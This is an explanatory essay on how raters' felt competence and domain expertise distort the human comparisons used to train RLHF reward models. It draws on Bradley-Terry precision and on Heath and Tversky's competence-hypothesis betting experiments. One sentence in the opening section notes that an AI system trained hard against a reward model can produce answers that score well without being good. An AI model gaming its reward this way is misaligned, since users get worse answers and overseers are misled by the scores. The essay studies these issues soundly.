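# How raters' felt competence shapes the human feedback used to train reward models

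## How comparisons train a reward model, and where a rater's competence enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. A rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers use many of these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers. They then train the AI system to produce answers that score well. This method assumes that raters can tell which answer is better, but most people can do that only in some domains.

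Suppose a rater who used to cook in a restaurant compares two answers on how to braise beef shoulder. One recommends three hours at a simmer, the other forty minutes at a hard boil, and she knows at once that the hard boil would leave the meat tough. In her next pair, the answers are for a freelance designer who wants to know whether he can deduct part of his rent from his taxes. Both answers are fluent, and they list different conditions. She has never dealt with the tax rules and has no idea which answer is right, but she has to choose one. Both of her choices enter the training data in the same form, as a preference for one answer over the other.

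### From comparisons to a score

Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers ask for comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. "Better" here only means better than the other answer on the screen, so both answers may be wrong.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a large public collection of just over 40,000 pairs of answers, judged by more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Three to five raters judged each pair independently on a six-step scale, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, and wrote a sentence or two to justify the choice. They could search the web but could not use a language model. Raters needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and experience in software engineering to judge code.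 So developers already select for knowledge, but by broad field, and a chemistry degree does little to prepare a rater for a question about geology. Wang and colleagues then kept the three ratings of each pair that agreed best, discarded the pair if those three lay more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged them into one label.

The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Engineers adjust its parameters until the answers raters chose tend to score above those they rejected. Most teams discard the grades at this point and keep only which answer the rater chose. In the last step, the AI system writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the system close to its starting version, because the reward model is only an approximation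 and a system trained hard against it can produce answers that score well but aren't good.

Human comparisons now cover less of training than they once did. Where a program can check the result, as with mathematics or code, developers reward correctness directly. AI systems also do much of the comparing. Lambert estimates in *Lecture 7* that an AI judgment costs less than a cent, while a human one costs one to ten dollars or more. People still matter where no program can check the answer. As described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia trained its model mainly on checkable tasks, then added a separate RLHF stage for instruction following, robustness and the general quality of interaction. The reward model for that stage was trained on human comparisons, some of them newly collected. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still engages workers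 for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".

Other teams collect no new feedback. *Rufus-Air* (2026), for example, uses an existing open reward model. That model comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which used human labels to guide a much larger volume of AI labelling, so the judgments of a few raters can influence many AI labels and the models later trained with them. The leading developers have not made public how they divide the work between people and AI. Tax advice, unlike a poem, has right answers, but no simple program can check them, so the rater has to.

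### The Bradley-Terry model and precision

The standard link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and σ (sigma) is the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, large positive numbers come close to 100% and large negative numbers come close to 0%. If answer A's reward is higher by 1, then σ(1) = 1/(1 + 0.37) ≈ 0.73, and raters should pick A about 73% of the time. Fitting a reward model means working back from the raters' choices to the rewards. If 73 of 100 raters picked A, the difference that fits best is about 1. Only differences matter, since adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction.

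One consequence is that the formula treats disagreement as a sign that two answers are close in quality. For the tax pair that may be quite wrong: one answer could cost the designer a fine, and raters split only because they cannot tell which. Researchers therefore often add a number for how closely a rater's choices follow the reward difference. This is the precision, β (beta):

P(A over B) = σ(β(r_A − r_B))

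Suppose the better answer in each of the cook's two pairs scores 1 point higher than the other, and her β is 3 for cooking and 0.2 for tax. She would then pick the better cooking answer 95% of the time and the better tax answer 55% of the time. If her β were 0, she would pick the better answer 50% of the time.

Ordinary training treats precision, β, as one constant, in effect 1, for every rater and every question. Given many choices like the cook's, it would fit a difference of 3 to the cooking pair and 0.2 to the tax pair, although the true differences are equal. The error then carries over into the AI system. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the best policy under the usual penalty, in which training multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by e raised to the fitted difference divided by the penalty's strength.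 With a strength of 1, training multiplies the odds of the better cooking answer by about 20, and those of the better tax answer by about 1.2. A real reward model shares its parameters across all prompts, so the exact numbers would differ, but training would still favor good tax answers too weakly.

More data of the same kind does not fix this because, as *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) points out, the likelihood depends only on the product of β and the reward difference. A large difference that raters judge badly can produce the same data as a small one that they judge well. Methods that estimate β therefore need another source of information, such as comparing raters with one another.

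Pooling raters of different competence can shrink the fitted difference between two answers. If the cook's cooking judgments (β = 3) are combined with an equal number from someone who chooses at random, the share favoring the better answer falls to about 73%, and the fitted difference drops from 3 to just under 1. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on differences in how raters use a scoring scale, argues more generally that the usual objective drops the label identifying the rater, so the result fits an average rater who matches no actual one.

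*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) already let β depend on both the rater and the pair, and noted that the leading algorithms of the time treated all feedback as if it came from one source. Liu and colleagues likewise object to giving each rater a single β, because the same person may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less so on others. A low β also doesn't always mean a lack of knowledge, since an expert who is tired or bored has one too. And a β near zero is a bad description of a rater who reliably prefers whichever answer sounds more assured, because that error has little to do with chance.

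Agreement between raters would be an obvious check, but a review cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that most of the major RLHF papers do not report it in their methods. Wang and colleagues report a high weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. They attribute this partly to careful recruitment and partly to removing outlying ratings and disputed pairs beforehand. That filtering could discard correct ratings, since the outlier on a hard tax question might be the only rater who knew the rule.

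Some newer reward models don't use the Bradley-Terry formula. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) trained a generative reward model, a language model that writes its verdict as text, by rewarding it for matching the preference rankings in the data. This method treats the rankings as ground truth, regardless of what the rater knew.

### Expertise, felt competence, confidence and values

Expertise is how well a rater can actually judge outputs in a domain. A cook may have expertise in braising but not in tax. Daniels-Koch and Freedman define it as the ability to assess behaviour reliably according to one's own underlying preferences, so two experts can want different things. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from a public dataset, someone asks who the South African president is. One answer names Jacob Zuma, and the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change.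 The rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer, but a person who had never heard of either man could have recorded the same preference because the longer answer sounded more careful.

Felt competence is how knowledgeable a rater feels in a domain, which can differ from how much the rater knows. The cook feels knowledgeable about cooking but not about tax law, and she is right about both. But a bookkeeper who has prepared tax returns for small firms for twenty years might think of tax law as something lawyers know. She could pick the correct answer nine times in ten while feeling that she is guessing, so her expertise would be high and her felt competence low. A man who listens to personal-finance podcasts might feel well informed about tax, yet make choices that are barely better than chance.

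Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, studied people who claim to know things that do not exist. In one set of experiments, summarised by the Association for Psychological Science in *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, 100 participants rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 financial terms. The researchers had invented three of the terms, including "fixed-rate deduction". People who thought they knew more about finance claimed more knowledge of the invented terms, regardless of what they actually knew. The effect also depended on the domain, with people who felt strong in biology overclaiming in biology. In *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (2024), the same psychologists found that real experts overclaim less, while people who merely see themselves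 as experts overclaim more. None of these participants was rating AI outputs, but a rater who half recognises a deduction that does not exist is in much the same position.

Stated confidence is narrower than felt competence. It is a rater's report of how sure they are of one judgment, and it can change while felt competence stays the same. The cook might say 95% for the braise and 60% for a question about laminated pastry, and feel competent in cooking both times. She says 55% for the rent deduction.

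Calibration is the match between such reports and the share of judgments that prove correct, so it can't be measured from a single answer. If the cook was right on about 55 of every 100 tax comparisons where she said 55%, she is well calibrated, even though she knows almost nothing about tax. The bookkeeper, who is right 90% of the time but says 55%, is an expert with poor calibration. For a poem there may be no correct choice, in which case calibration in this sense can't be measured.

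Researchers can separately measure people's ability at a task, their opinion of that ability and their confidence in each answer. *Face matching and metacognition* did this with participants who decided whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Confidence was a better guide to whether an answer was right among participants with higher measured ability. If the same holds for judging AI outputs, confidence ratings are least informative when they come from the least able raters, whose mistakes most need catching.

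The remaining factor is the rater's values, meaning how good they would consider each outcome if they knew the relevant facts. The cook wants people to get accurate instructions and fair warning of what could go wrong, whether they are cooking a roast or filing a tax return. If a tax adviser explains the rule to her and she switches her choice, her original choice came from ignorance, and it would be a mistake to train a system on it as if it reflected her values. If she still prefers the more cautious answer after the explanation, that preference does seem to reflect her values. This definition is provisional, since it is not always clear what someone would want if they knew more.

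### Where competence enters

Competence can enter at the choice itself, in the risk a rater accepts, in the decision to abstain, and in the confidence rating.

A rater's competence most plainly affects which answer she chooses. Without expertise, the cook picks the worse tax answer more often, whether she guesses or relies on visible features such as length or tone. Felt competence instead affects how much a rater trusts her own judgment. The overconfident podcast listener rejects a correct answer that surprises him, while the underconfident bookkeeper accepts an incorrect one that sounds official.

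Felt competence can also affect a rater's choice between a bold answer and a safe one. Suppose the cook thinks a bold recipe and a bold tax deduction each have an 80% chance of working, with equal gains if they work. If the recipe fails, she loses $200 of meat, and if the deduction fails, she pays a $200 fine. If she picks the bold recipe but the safe tax answer only because she feels more competent at cooking, her choices show a competence effect, which is a change in choice caused by felt competence while judged probabilities and outcomes stay the same. Psychologists have found such effects in experiments with bets. A reward model fitted to her choices would score bold tax advice low, as though she disapproved of it.

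Raters can decline to judge a pair only if the form allows it. The raters in Wang and colleagues' project could mark both answers as invalid, but the listed options included neither a tie nor "I cannot judge this". Where raters may decline, felt competence probably has a large influence on who does. A bookkeeper who feels unsure about tax might skip the tax questions, while someone who feels confident after listening to podcasts on the subject answers them.

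Confidence ratings matter most when developers use them to weight comparisons, because raters who wrongly feel competent then get extra influence. Graded scales can have a similar effect even when nobody asks about confidence, since a rater may choose "slightly better" because the difference is small or because they are unsure. Wang and colleagues noticed that raters from one of their two suppliers mostly gave firm verdicts, while the other supplier's raters, who worked on the multilingual questions, hedged more often. They suggest that the first supplier may have trained its raters to judge strongly, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the answers closer together, but the ratings alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

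## Felt competence changes which bets people accept

Psychologists use bets to study competence effects like the cook's, because they can hold the prize and probability fixed and see what else affects whether people accept a bet.

### Ellsberg's two boxes

Daniel Ellsberg started this line of research with *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). Heath and Tversky retell his simplest example in *Preference and Belief* (1991). One box holds 50 red and 50 green balls. Another holds 100 red and green balls, but you don't know how many of each. You name a color, draw a ball without looking and win $20 if the ball is that color. Most people would rather draw from the 50/50 box, and they don't care which color they bet on.

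This is a problem for a well-known way of measuring belief, which Frank Ramsey proposed and Leonard Savage developed. If you are indifferent between $20 if it rains tomorrow and $20 if a red ball comes out of a box with 30% red balls, they would say your probability of rain is 30%. By the same logic, someone who prefers to bet on red from the 50/50 box must think red is less than 50% likely in the unknown box. But the same person also prefers to bet on green from the 50/50 box, so they must think green is less than 50% likely in the unknown box too. Since every ball is red or green, the two probabilities must add up to 100%, so they can't both be below 50%. Ellsberg concluded that people also react to the quality of the information behind a probability. Psychologists call the preference for known odds ambiguity aversion.

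The preference is easy to reproduce. Fox, Goedde-Menke and Tannenbaum (2021), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Epistemic Uncertainty*, found it in 71% of 200 people online and 68% of 567 German business students, some of whom played for real prizes.

Ambiguity aversion predicts choices less well outside bets on balls drawn from boxes. Heath and Tversky describe a 1971 experiment in which William Howell had people throw a dart at a target and spin a roulette wheel, and they won only if both succeeded. Howell varied how much of the risk lay in each part while keeping the overall chance of winning the same. People knew the odds on the wheel but not their own hit rate, so anyone averse to ambiguity should have shifted the risk to the wheel. Instead, they preferred to rely on their skill in 87% of choices.

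### The competence hypothesis

Heath and Tversky proposed that, "holding judged probability constant", people prefer to bet on subjects where they feel knowledgeable or competent. Suppose a football fan gives her team a 70% chance of winning a game and a candidate a 70% chance of winning an election. If both bets pay $20, the standard theory implies she should be indifferent. On the competence hypothesis, she prefers the football bet.

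The hypothesis compares bets that a person judges equally likely to win, whether or not her judgments are accurate. If she is overconfident about football, the football bet is actually less likely to win, but the hypothesis predicts that she will still prefer it. The hypothesis is therefore about felt competence rather than expertise. Heath and Tversky assume that this feeling depends on what a person knows relative to what can be known, so a reminder that other people know more can weaken it. Ellsberg's result would then be a special case, because the person betting doesn't know the mix of balls in the unknown box, although somebody could find it out.

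### Betting on one's own answers

In Heath and Tversky's first experiment, 55 students answered 30 general-knowledge questions with four options each and rated their confidence in each answer from 25% (a pure guess) to 100%. They then chose between two bets. For example, a student who was 75% sure could bet on being right or on drawing a winning chip from a bag in which 75 of the 100 chips won. One group played for course credit and the other for cash, with $1.50 for each winning bet on ten randomly chosen questions.

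The students' choices depended on their confidence, whereas a student averse to ambiguity would always take the chips, whose odds are exact. The paid students bet on their own answers 29% of the time when they were at most 50% sure and 55% of the time when they were at least 75% sure. Among the unpaid students, the figures were 22% and 69%. Heath and Tversky repeated the experiment with a lottery 6% better or worse than the student's stated confidence. At 75% confidence, students chose their own answer 70% of the time even when the lottery had the better odds.

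When students instead had to bet that their own answer was wrong, they preferred the chips about 60% of the time, and their confidence made no systematic difference. Heath and Tversky suggest that people prefer betting on their beliefs to betting against them, though they concede that "one of the other three answers is right" may simply be a less appealing bet.

Confidence and knowledge rose together in this experiment, so the students may only have been misusing the probability scale. To check, Heath and Tversky measured the two separately. Students predicted 14 football games a week for five weeks, and 100 volunteers at the Republican National Convention of August 1988 estimated the chance that George Bush would carry each of 13 states. Everyone also rated their knowledge of each game or state on a five-point scale. At the same stated probability, people bet on their own prediction rather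 than on chance more often when they rated their knowledge as high. Bets on judgment won less often than bets on chance, at 64% against 73% for football and 78% against 80% for the election.

Heath and Tversky also tested a simpler explanation, that people back their own judgment whenever they expect to win. They asked 108 students open-ended questions, such as which film would win the Oscar for best picture, where even a good guess is likely to be wrong. When students felt they knew the subject but gave their guess less than an even chance, they still preferred betting on it to the matched lottery 61% of the time, compared with 36% when they felt they didn't know the subject.

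### Strong domain, weak domain and chance

For their fourth experiment, Heath and Tversky looked for people who felt competent in one domain and incompetent in another. They asked 110 psychology students to rate their knowledge of football and politics on a nine-point scale. Twenty-five rated themselves above the midpoint for one subject and below it for the other, and 23 of them took part. Twelve of the participants had rated themselves higher in politics and eleven in football.

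At the first session, each student predicted the winners of 20 football games and of 20 states in the 1988 presidential election, and gave each prediction a probability between 50% and 100%. Heath and Tversky paid them by a scoring rule under which people earn most, on average, by stating what they believe. They then used the answers to build sets of three bets with equal judged probability. For example, a student who felt strong in football might have given a 70% chance to both one team and Bush in Ohio. At the second session, she would rank a bet on that team, a bet on Bush in Ohio and a draw from a bag with 70 winning chips out of 100. To encourage careful ranking, Heath and Tversky told students they would play 80% of their first choices and 20% of their second choices for real.

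| Bet | Mean rank (1 is best) | Ranked first | Would have won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction in the strong domain | 1.64 | 56% | 60% |
| Chance | 2.12 | 21% | 69% |
| Prediction in the weak domain | 2.23 | 23% | 64% |

Ambiguity aversion could explain why students preferred betting on the chips to betting on their weak domain, but not why they preferred betting on their strong domain to betting on the chips, because the chance that a football prediction is right stays vague however much football one watches. The preference hardly depended on the stated probability, except at 100%, where the chips guaranteed a win. Most of the effect came from the strong domain, since the weak domain ranked only slightly below the chips.

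The students' favorite bets were also the ones that won least often. All three bets in a set had the same stated probability, so the differences in the last column come from calibration. The chip bets won about as often as stated. The students' predictions came true less often than they had estimated, and the shortfall was larger in the domain where they felt strong. Heath and Tversky put the cost of betting on the strong domain at 15% of expected earnings (the rounded figures in the table give 13%). The football fans could still have predicted football better than politics overall and lost more of their football bets because they were too sure of themselves.

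A further test with 93 people gave a similar result for quantities. They set ranges that they were 80% sure contained quantities such as the driving distance from San Francisco to Los Angeles. In most cases they preferred a bet on their own range to a lottery with an 80% chance of winning, although only 69% of those bets paid off.

### Were the probability judgments biased?

All of this relies on people reporting their probabilities correctly. A football fan who says 70% may believe 80%, and take the football bet because she thinks it is the better one. Her choice would then reflect an ordinary belief that she had misreported.

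The fifth experiment avoids the problem because the students didn't have to state probabilities. Heath and Tversky asked 68 students for the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket that paid $15 if a given statement was true. One ticket paid if the air distance between New York and San Francisco was more than 2,500 miles, and different students priced a ticket that paid if it was less. A matching pair of tickets concerned the distance between Beijing and Bangkok, which the students presumably knew less about. The experiment used twelve such sets.

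Suppose a student thinks "more than 2,500 miles" has probability p. That ticket is worth 15p dollars on average and the opposite ticket is worth 15(1 − p), so the two have an average value of $7.50 whatever p is. A mistake about p makes one ticket look better and the other look worse by the same amount, so the average stays at $7.50. If students pay more on average for both sides of a familiar question, a misjudged p can't be the reason.

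The students did pay more for familiar tickets, an average of $7.12 compared with $5.96 for unfamiliar ones. That is a premium of nearly 20%, and the familiar side was priced higher in 11 of the 12 sets. They paid $7 for a ticket on a coin toss with the same prize, so they valued familiar questions about the same as a coin toss and unfamiliar ones less. In the fourth experiment, by contrast, the strong domain had stood out. The argument assumes that a person's beliefs in the two sides add up to one. It also relies on Heath and Tversky's own judgment of which questions were familiar, since the students did not rate their knowledge.

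Heath and Tversky had two other replies to the charge of bias. If people understated their probabilities in domains they knew, they should have been less overconfident there, but in the fourth experiment they were more overconfident. The students also had reason to take their probability judgments seriously, because stating a probability under a scoring rule is itself a kind of bet.

### Credit and blame

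Heath and Tversky suggest that the effect arises because a bet can bring credit or blame as well as money. A football expert who wins can credit her knowledge, and if she loses she can call the result an upset. Someone who knows nothing about football gets little credit for winning, since he was obviously guessing, and may look foolish if he loses. When the bet is on a chip drawn from a bag, winning and losing are both luck. The balance of credit to blame is therefore best in a person's strong domain, worst in their weak one and somewhere in between for chance. The students in the fourth experiment ranked their bets in the same order. Heath and Tversky allow for an exception where experts are supposed to know all the facts, because an expert's failure there is probably more embarrassing than a novice's.

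Heath and Tversky also mention a cognitive explanation, that people learn from experience that they do better in situations they understand and may keep favoring those situations even when an experimenter has made the odds equal. They thought credit and blame mattered more, but a preference for domains people know well fits both explanations, and their experiments do not distinguish between the two.

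One of their smaller studies does fit the idea of blame well. They let 184 people choose whether to try to win $5 by guessing how a randomly chosen stock would move tomorrow or by guessing how it had moved yesterday without looking it up. People had no more information for one guess than for the other, yet 67% preferred to guess about tomorrow. Other people already know yesterday's price, and a guess about it may already be wrong when someone makes it.

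Studies with observers test blame more directly. In 1986, Shawn Curley, Frank Yates and Richard Abrams found that people avoided the unknown box more strongly when they expected others to see what was in it. According to Fox and colleagues, Stefan Trautmann and co-authors found the same in 2008, and the aversion shrank or vanished when observers did not know which outcome the person wanted and so could not assign credit or blame. People who scored high on a scale of fear of negative evaluation showed more aversion. Yiu and Feldman have since planned a large online replication of the 1986 study, and PCI RR's *Reducing ambiguity in the psychological understanding of ambiguity avoidance* (2022) approved the plan before any data existed. All this work concerns the unknown box, where people risk blame for little possible credit, so it is weaker evidence about why people would pay extra to bet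 on a subject they feel they know.

Fox and colleagues tested a related idea with a third kind of bet, using a box of 101 red and black chips in an unknown mix. People could bet on the color of a single chip drawn from the box or on which color was in the majority. Someone with no idea of the mix has a 50% chance of winning either bet. But if she bets on red when most of the chips are black, she can still win the single draw by luck, while she is certain to lose the majority bet. Among people who consistently avoided the unknown box, 65% in the online sample and 56% of the German students preferred the single draw. They seem to have disliked betting on a fact they didn't know, and to have minded less when luck also affected the result.

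*Information Gaps for Risk and Ambiguity* sets out a model that may explain these choices without blame. In the model, an uncertain prospect raises unanswered questions, and gambling on it draws more attention to them. People avoid the gamble if the questions are unpleasant to think about and may seek it out if they are pleasant. A football fan, for example, might bet on Saturday's game because they enjoy wondering about it.

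### Comparative ignorance

In 1995, Craig Fox and Tversky argued that ambiguity aversion depends on comparison, a claim they called the comparative ignorance hypothesis. People who consider an uncertain event by itself estimate how likely it is and pay little attention to how much they know. If they compare it with a more familiar event, or think of someone better informed, a bet on it becomes less appealing.

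*Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Phenomenon* (Arlo-Costa and Helzner, 2005) describes a study in which Fox and Tversky asked 141 Stanford students what they would pay for a ticket that won $100 if a chip of a given color came out of a bag. Students who saw only a bag with a 50/50 mix of colors offered $17.94 on average, and students who saw only a bag with an unknown mix offered $18.42. Students who priced both offered $24.34 for the 50/50 bag and $14.85 for the unknown one. The aversion to the unknown mix appeared only when the same person priced both bags.

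Other researchers have had mixed results. Chow and Sarin, in *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Paradox* (2001), also found a larger price gap when people valued the bets together, but a gap remained when they valued them separately. Dolan and Jones (2004), in *Explaining attitudes towards ambiguity*, had 93 people value gambles over a range of probabilities and found no support for the hypothesis. *Ambiguity in Individual Choice and Market Environments* reports support from an experimental market. Arlo-Costa and Helzner tested 97 students at Carnegie Mellon. Before any other bag was mentioned, one group priced a $55 ticket on a 50/50 bag at $15.33 and another priced the same ticket on an unknown bag at $5.42. In a second pair of groups, the prices were $13.65 and $6.40.

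Fox and Tversky anticipated such results. They wrote that the comparison in a person's mind is what matters, and that someone who sees only the unknown bag may think of a 50/50 bag unprompted. That is plausible, but it makes the strong form of the hypothesis hard to refute, since any aversion that appears when no comparison is presented could come from one the participant made unprompted. The weaker claim, that contrast enlarges the effect, has better support. In one study, Fox and colleagues told half the participants that most people in their city were familiar with the two soccer teams in question. Hearing this lowered their felt competence. They rated their own knowledge at 2.31 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.68 for the others.

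The students in Heath and Tversky's fourth experiment also compared bets directly, ranking a strong bet, a weak bet and a lottery side by side. The effect might have been smaller if each student had seen only one of them.

### Control or competence

Goodie and Young (2007), in *The skill element in decision making under uncertainty*, doubt that felt competence is the main cause. They suggest that people take more risks whenever a task involves a skill that can be learned, even if they haven't learned it. They call this property of the task "control". A person might accept a poor bet on such a task to improve at it.

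In their first experiment, students compared pairs of states or cities by population, stated their confidence in each answer, and then accepted or declined a fair bet. Some were offered bets on their answers. A student who was 75% sure, for example, would win 100 points if she was right and lose 300 if she was wrong, which averages zero at those odds. Other students were offered bets with the same kind of odds and payoffs that looked like random draws, but the computer secretly settled them by whether the student's earlier answer was correct. Students accepted 75.8% of the bets on their answers and 55.5% of the bets that looked random. When Goodie and Young repeated the experiment with 185 students, the figures were 71.9% and 45.6%.

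Goodie and Young looked for a competence effect by giving different groups questions of different difficulty, from driving distances to city populations. Students accepted more bets on the topics where they scored better, but they were also more confident on those topics. When bets were compared at equal confidence, the topics no longer followed a consistent order in how often students accepted bets. Within topics, students who scored better were slightly more willing to bet in one version of the experiment but not in the other.

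That is weaker support for the competence hypothesis than Heath and Tversky found, but Goodie and Young used a different measure. They sorted people and topics by accuracy, which is closer to expertise than to felt competence. Even on the hardest topic the students got about 70% of the answers right, so they may not have felt lost. In the repeat with 185 students, Goodie and Young did ask how competent people felt. Those betting on their own answers felt slightly less competent than those who saw random draws, but accepted far more bets. Their beliefs about how much they could improve in a week set the two groups apart.

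Control does not easily explain Heath and Tversky's fourth experiment, though. People can learn to predict both football and elections, so control alone gives no reason to prefer bets in one's strong domain. Goodie and Young point to the unusual sample, which included only the 25 of 110 students who rated themselves above the midpoint in one domain and below it in the other. These students may have felt exceptionally weak in their weak domain, and ranking the bets side by side could have sharpened the contrast. These are fair objections to the size of the effect, but the third experiment did not select people this way, and rated knowledge still made a difference there.

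Klein, Cerully and colleagues (2010), in *Ability, chance, and ambiguity aversion*, tried to separate control from ambiguity. In the usual experiment, a bet on one's own knowledge differs from a lottery in both, because its outcome depends on the person and its odds are vague. Klein and colleagues made the odds vague for a reason unrelated to ability. They asked 47 students to imagine trying to win $100 through either a lottery with a 70% chance of winning or a quiz on pop culture, a subject on which students at that university rated themselves above average. The computer would pick the quiz at random from an easy set, which 90% of students could answer in full, and a hard set, which 50% could. Seventy percent of the participants chose the lottery, so felt competence did not make up for not knowing which quiz they would get.

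In their next experiment, 153 participants chose among three ways to win $5: a lottery with vague odds, an even quiz with one question from each of ten topics, and a quiz whose mix of topics was left to chance. The even quiz drew 58% of choices, the chance mix 26% and the lottery the rest. The pattern was similar when participants chose for another person with the same scores. Klein and colleagues concluded that people have two separate tendencies, to dislike ambiguity and to prefer ability to chance. However, the experimenter had told participants that their chances in the even quiz were high, so some may just have picked the bet they thought most likely to win.

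The same worry applies to their last experiment, in which 250 people could rely on a lottery or on one of two games that tested how well they spotted spelling errors. Sixty-three percent chose a spelling game, but picking at random among the three options would have given 67%. People who thought they had scored well were more likely to choose a spelling game. Klein and colleagues note that preferences for ability may therefore depend on judged probability, which the competence hypothesis is supposed to hold constant.

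### How strong the effect looks now

The reluctance to bet on a subject one feels ignorant about has held up best. Fox and colleagues tested it outside the laboratory with 721 people at a citizens' office in Münster, who chose between bets on an upcoming soccer match between Cologne and Augsburg. In one choice, they could win €100 if Cologne won or €100 if bookmakers currently favored Cologne. In the other, they could bet on Cologne not winning or on the bookmakers not favoring Cologne. Someone who thinks Cologne is more likely to be the favorite than to win should bet on the bookmakers' view in the first choice and on the match in the second. Betting on the match both times makes no sense in terms of probabilities, but it avoids betting on a fact that others already know.

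Of the 332 people who rated their knowledge lowest, 45% bet on the match both times and 19% bet on the bookmakers both times. Among those who rated their knowledge highest, the shares were 25% and 10%, but there were only 20 of them. Fox and colleagues had registered their predictions in advance. Their study links people's ratings of their own knowledge to the bets they avoid, but it does not repeat Heath and Tversky's experiments because it did not offer a matched lottery.

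*Knowledge at Wharton's How Ambiguity Aversion Affects Investment Choices* describes research in which investors' ambiguity aversion was 34% lower for a familiar stock than for a world stock index. This is only indirect support, because investors may not feel competent to judge a stock that is familiar to them.

People's preference for a bet in their strong domain over a lottery with the same odds seems less certain. Heath and Tversky found it repeatedly, but control could explain part of it, and their most striking figures come from 23 unusual students who saw the bets side by side. The evidence that felt competence affects choice is strong enough to take seriously, but the 20% premium shouldn't be assumed to hold in other settings.

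### Inferring beliefs from bets

Heath and Tversky concluded that if people's bets depend on how competent they feel, as well as on how likely they think an event is, it is "exceedingly difficult—if not impossible" to work out their beliefs from their bets.

Two sets of prices from the fifth experiment show how far off the inference can be. The median price was $7.50 for a ticket that paid $15 if more than 85% of Stanford undergraduates get campus housing, and $10 for the opposite ticket. Dividing by $15 gives implied probabilities of 50% and 67%, which add up to 117%. For a similar question about the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, the medians were $3 and $7, which imply probabilities that add up to only 67%. Different students priced each ticket, so no individual was being inconsistent. A general dislike of risk would have lowered the prices for both universities, so it can't explain why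 one total is above 100% and the other is far below.

Experimenters can also make the opposite mistake and interpret a change in belief as a change in preference. Earlier researchers told some participants to feel unsure about a stated probability, and concluded that people seek ambiguity when a loss is very likely. Heath and Tversky repeated the instruction, telling people to imagine running an insurance department whose best estimate of the chance of a claim was 90%. Of those told that they felt confident in the estimate, 29% expected to revise it downward, compared with 58% of those told that they felt considerable uncertainty. The uncertain group now thought the loss less likely, which is reason enough to find the vaguer gamble more attractive.

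Heath and Tversky distinguish a person's belief from the weight that belief carries in a choice. Someone may know that the chance of drawing the ace of spades is 1 in 52 and still bet as if it were higher. Later researchers gave each domain its own source function, so that the weight can differ between domains.

Heath and Tversky's winning tickets paid the same money whether the bet concerned football, politics or a chip drawn from a bag, so they did not need to ask what else people cared about, and they did not test values. They also did not study judgments like a rater's, where the choice itself is supposed to show which outcome the person thinks is better.

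## Risk tolerance that differs by domain while values stay the same

The cook's bold recipe and safe tax answer can come from the same values and the same judged probabilities if she gives the same probability less weight in tax than in cooking. Heath and Tversky described this possibility in words, and economists have since turned it into a formula that researchers can fit to people's choices.

### Source functions

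A source of uncertainty is a group of events that arise from one mechanism, such as draws from a particular box, the temperature in Paris or the movements of a stock index. Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Source Theory*, assume that a person has ordinary probabilities for the events in a source, which add up to 100%. A separate function then turns each probability into a weight:

W(E) = w_S(P(E))

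Here P(E) is how likely the person thinks event E is, and W(E) is the weight E gets in her choice. The source function w_S belongs to the source S. It gives 0 for an impossible event and 1 for a certain one, and it rises in between. A bet that pays x if E happens and a smaller amount y if it doesn't is then worth

W(E) · u(x) + (1 − W(E)) · u(y)

where u says how good each outcome is for the person. If w_S(p) = p for every source, this is the standard theory of expected utility. Otherwise there are three separate parts: u for values, P for beliefs, and w_S for whatever makes the same belief count for more in one domain than in another. Felt competence can act on w_S without touching the other two.

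The formula removes the contradiction in Ellsberg's example. Someone may think red is 50% likely in either box but give that 50% a weight of 0.5 for the known box and 0.4 for the unknown one. She then prefers the known box whichever color she bets on, and her probabilities still add up to 100%.

The theory requires equally likely events within a source to be interchangeable, as red and green are within each of Ellsberg's boxes. Baillon and colleagues call a source with this property uniform, and they expect researchers to decide in most cases what counts as a source. That decision is awkward for a rater. The cook may know when tax returns are due but nothing about the rules for home offices. "Tax" is then two sources for her, and a single function for the whole domain would describe her badly.

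Researchers also differ on how to obtain P. In an older two-stage approach, people judge a probability and the researcher transforms it with the weighting function known from bets with stated odds. *What Determines the Shape of the Probability Weighting Function Under Uncertainty?* (Kilka and Weber, 2001) extended that approach by letting the weighting function vary too. Source theory instead infers P from choices within a source, so it doesn't depend on people reporting their beliefs well.

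### Dislike and insensitivity

Source functions can differ in two ways, and only one of them is a general reluctance to bet.

To find out whether someone dislikes a source of uncertainty, Baillon and colleagues compare both sides of a bet. Suppose a woman finds a bet on a warm day in Paris just as attractive as a bet on her football team. If she would rather bet against her team than on a cool day, and she never shows the opposite pattern, she prefers football to Paris weather as a source. As with Heath and Tversky's paired tickets, a mistaken probability can't explain this preference. People also don't necessarily dislike every vague source. In a study by Tversky and Fox, basketball fans avoided bets on boxes with unknown contents but preferred betting on basketball games to betting on known odds.

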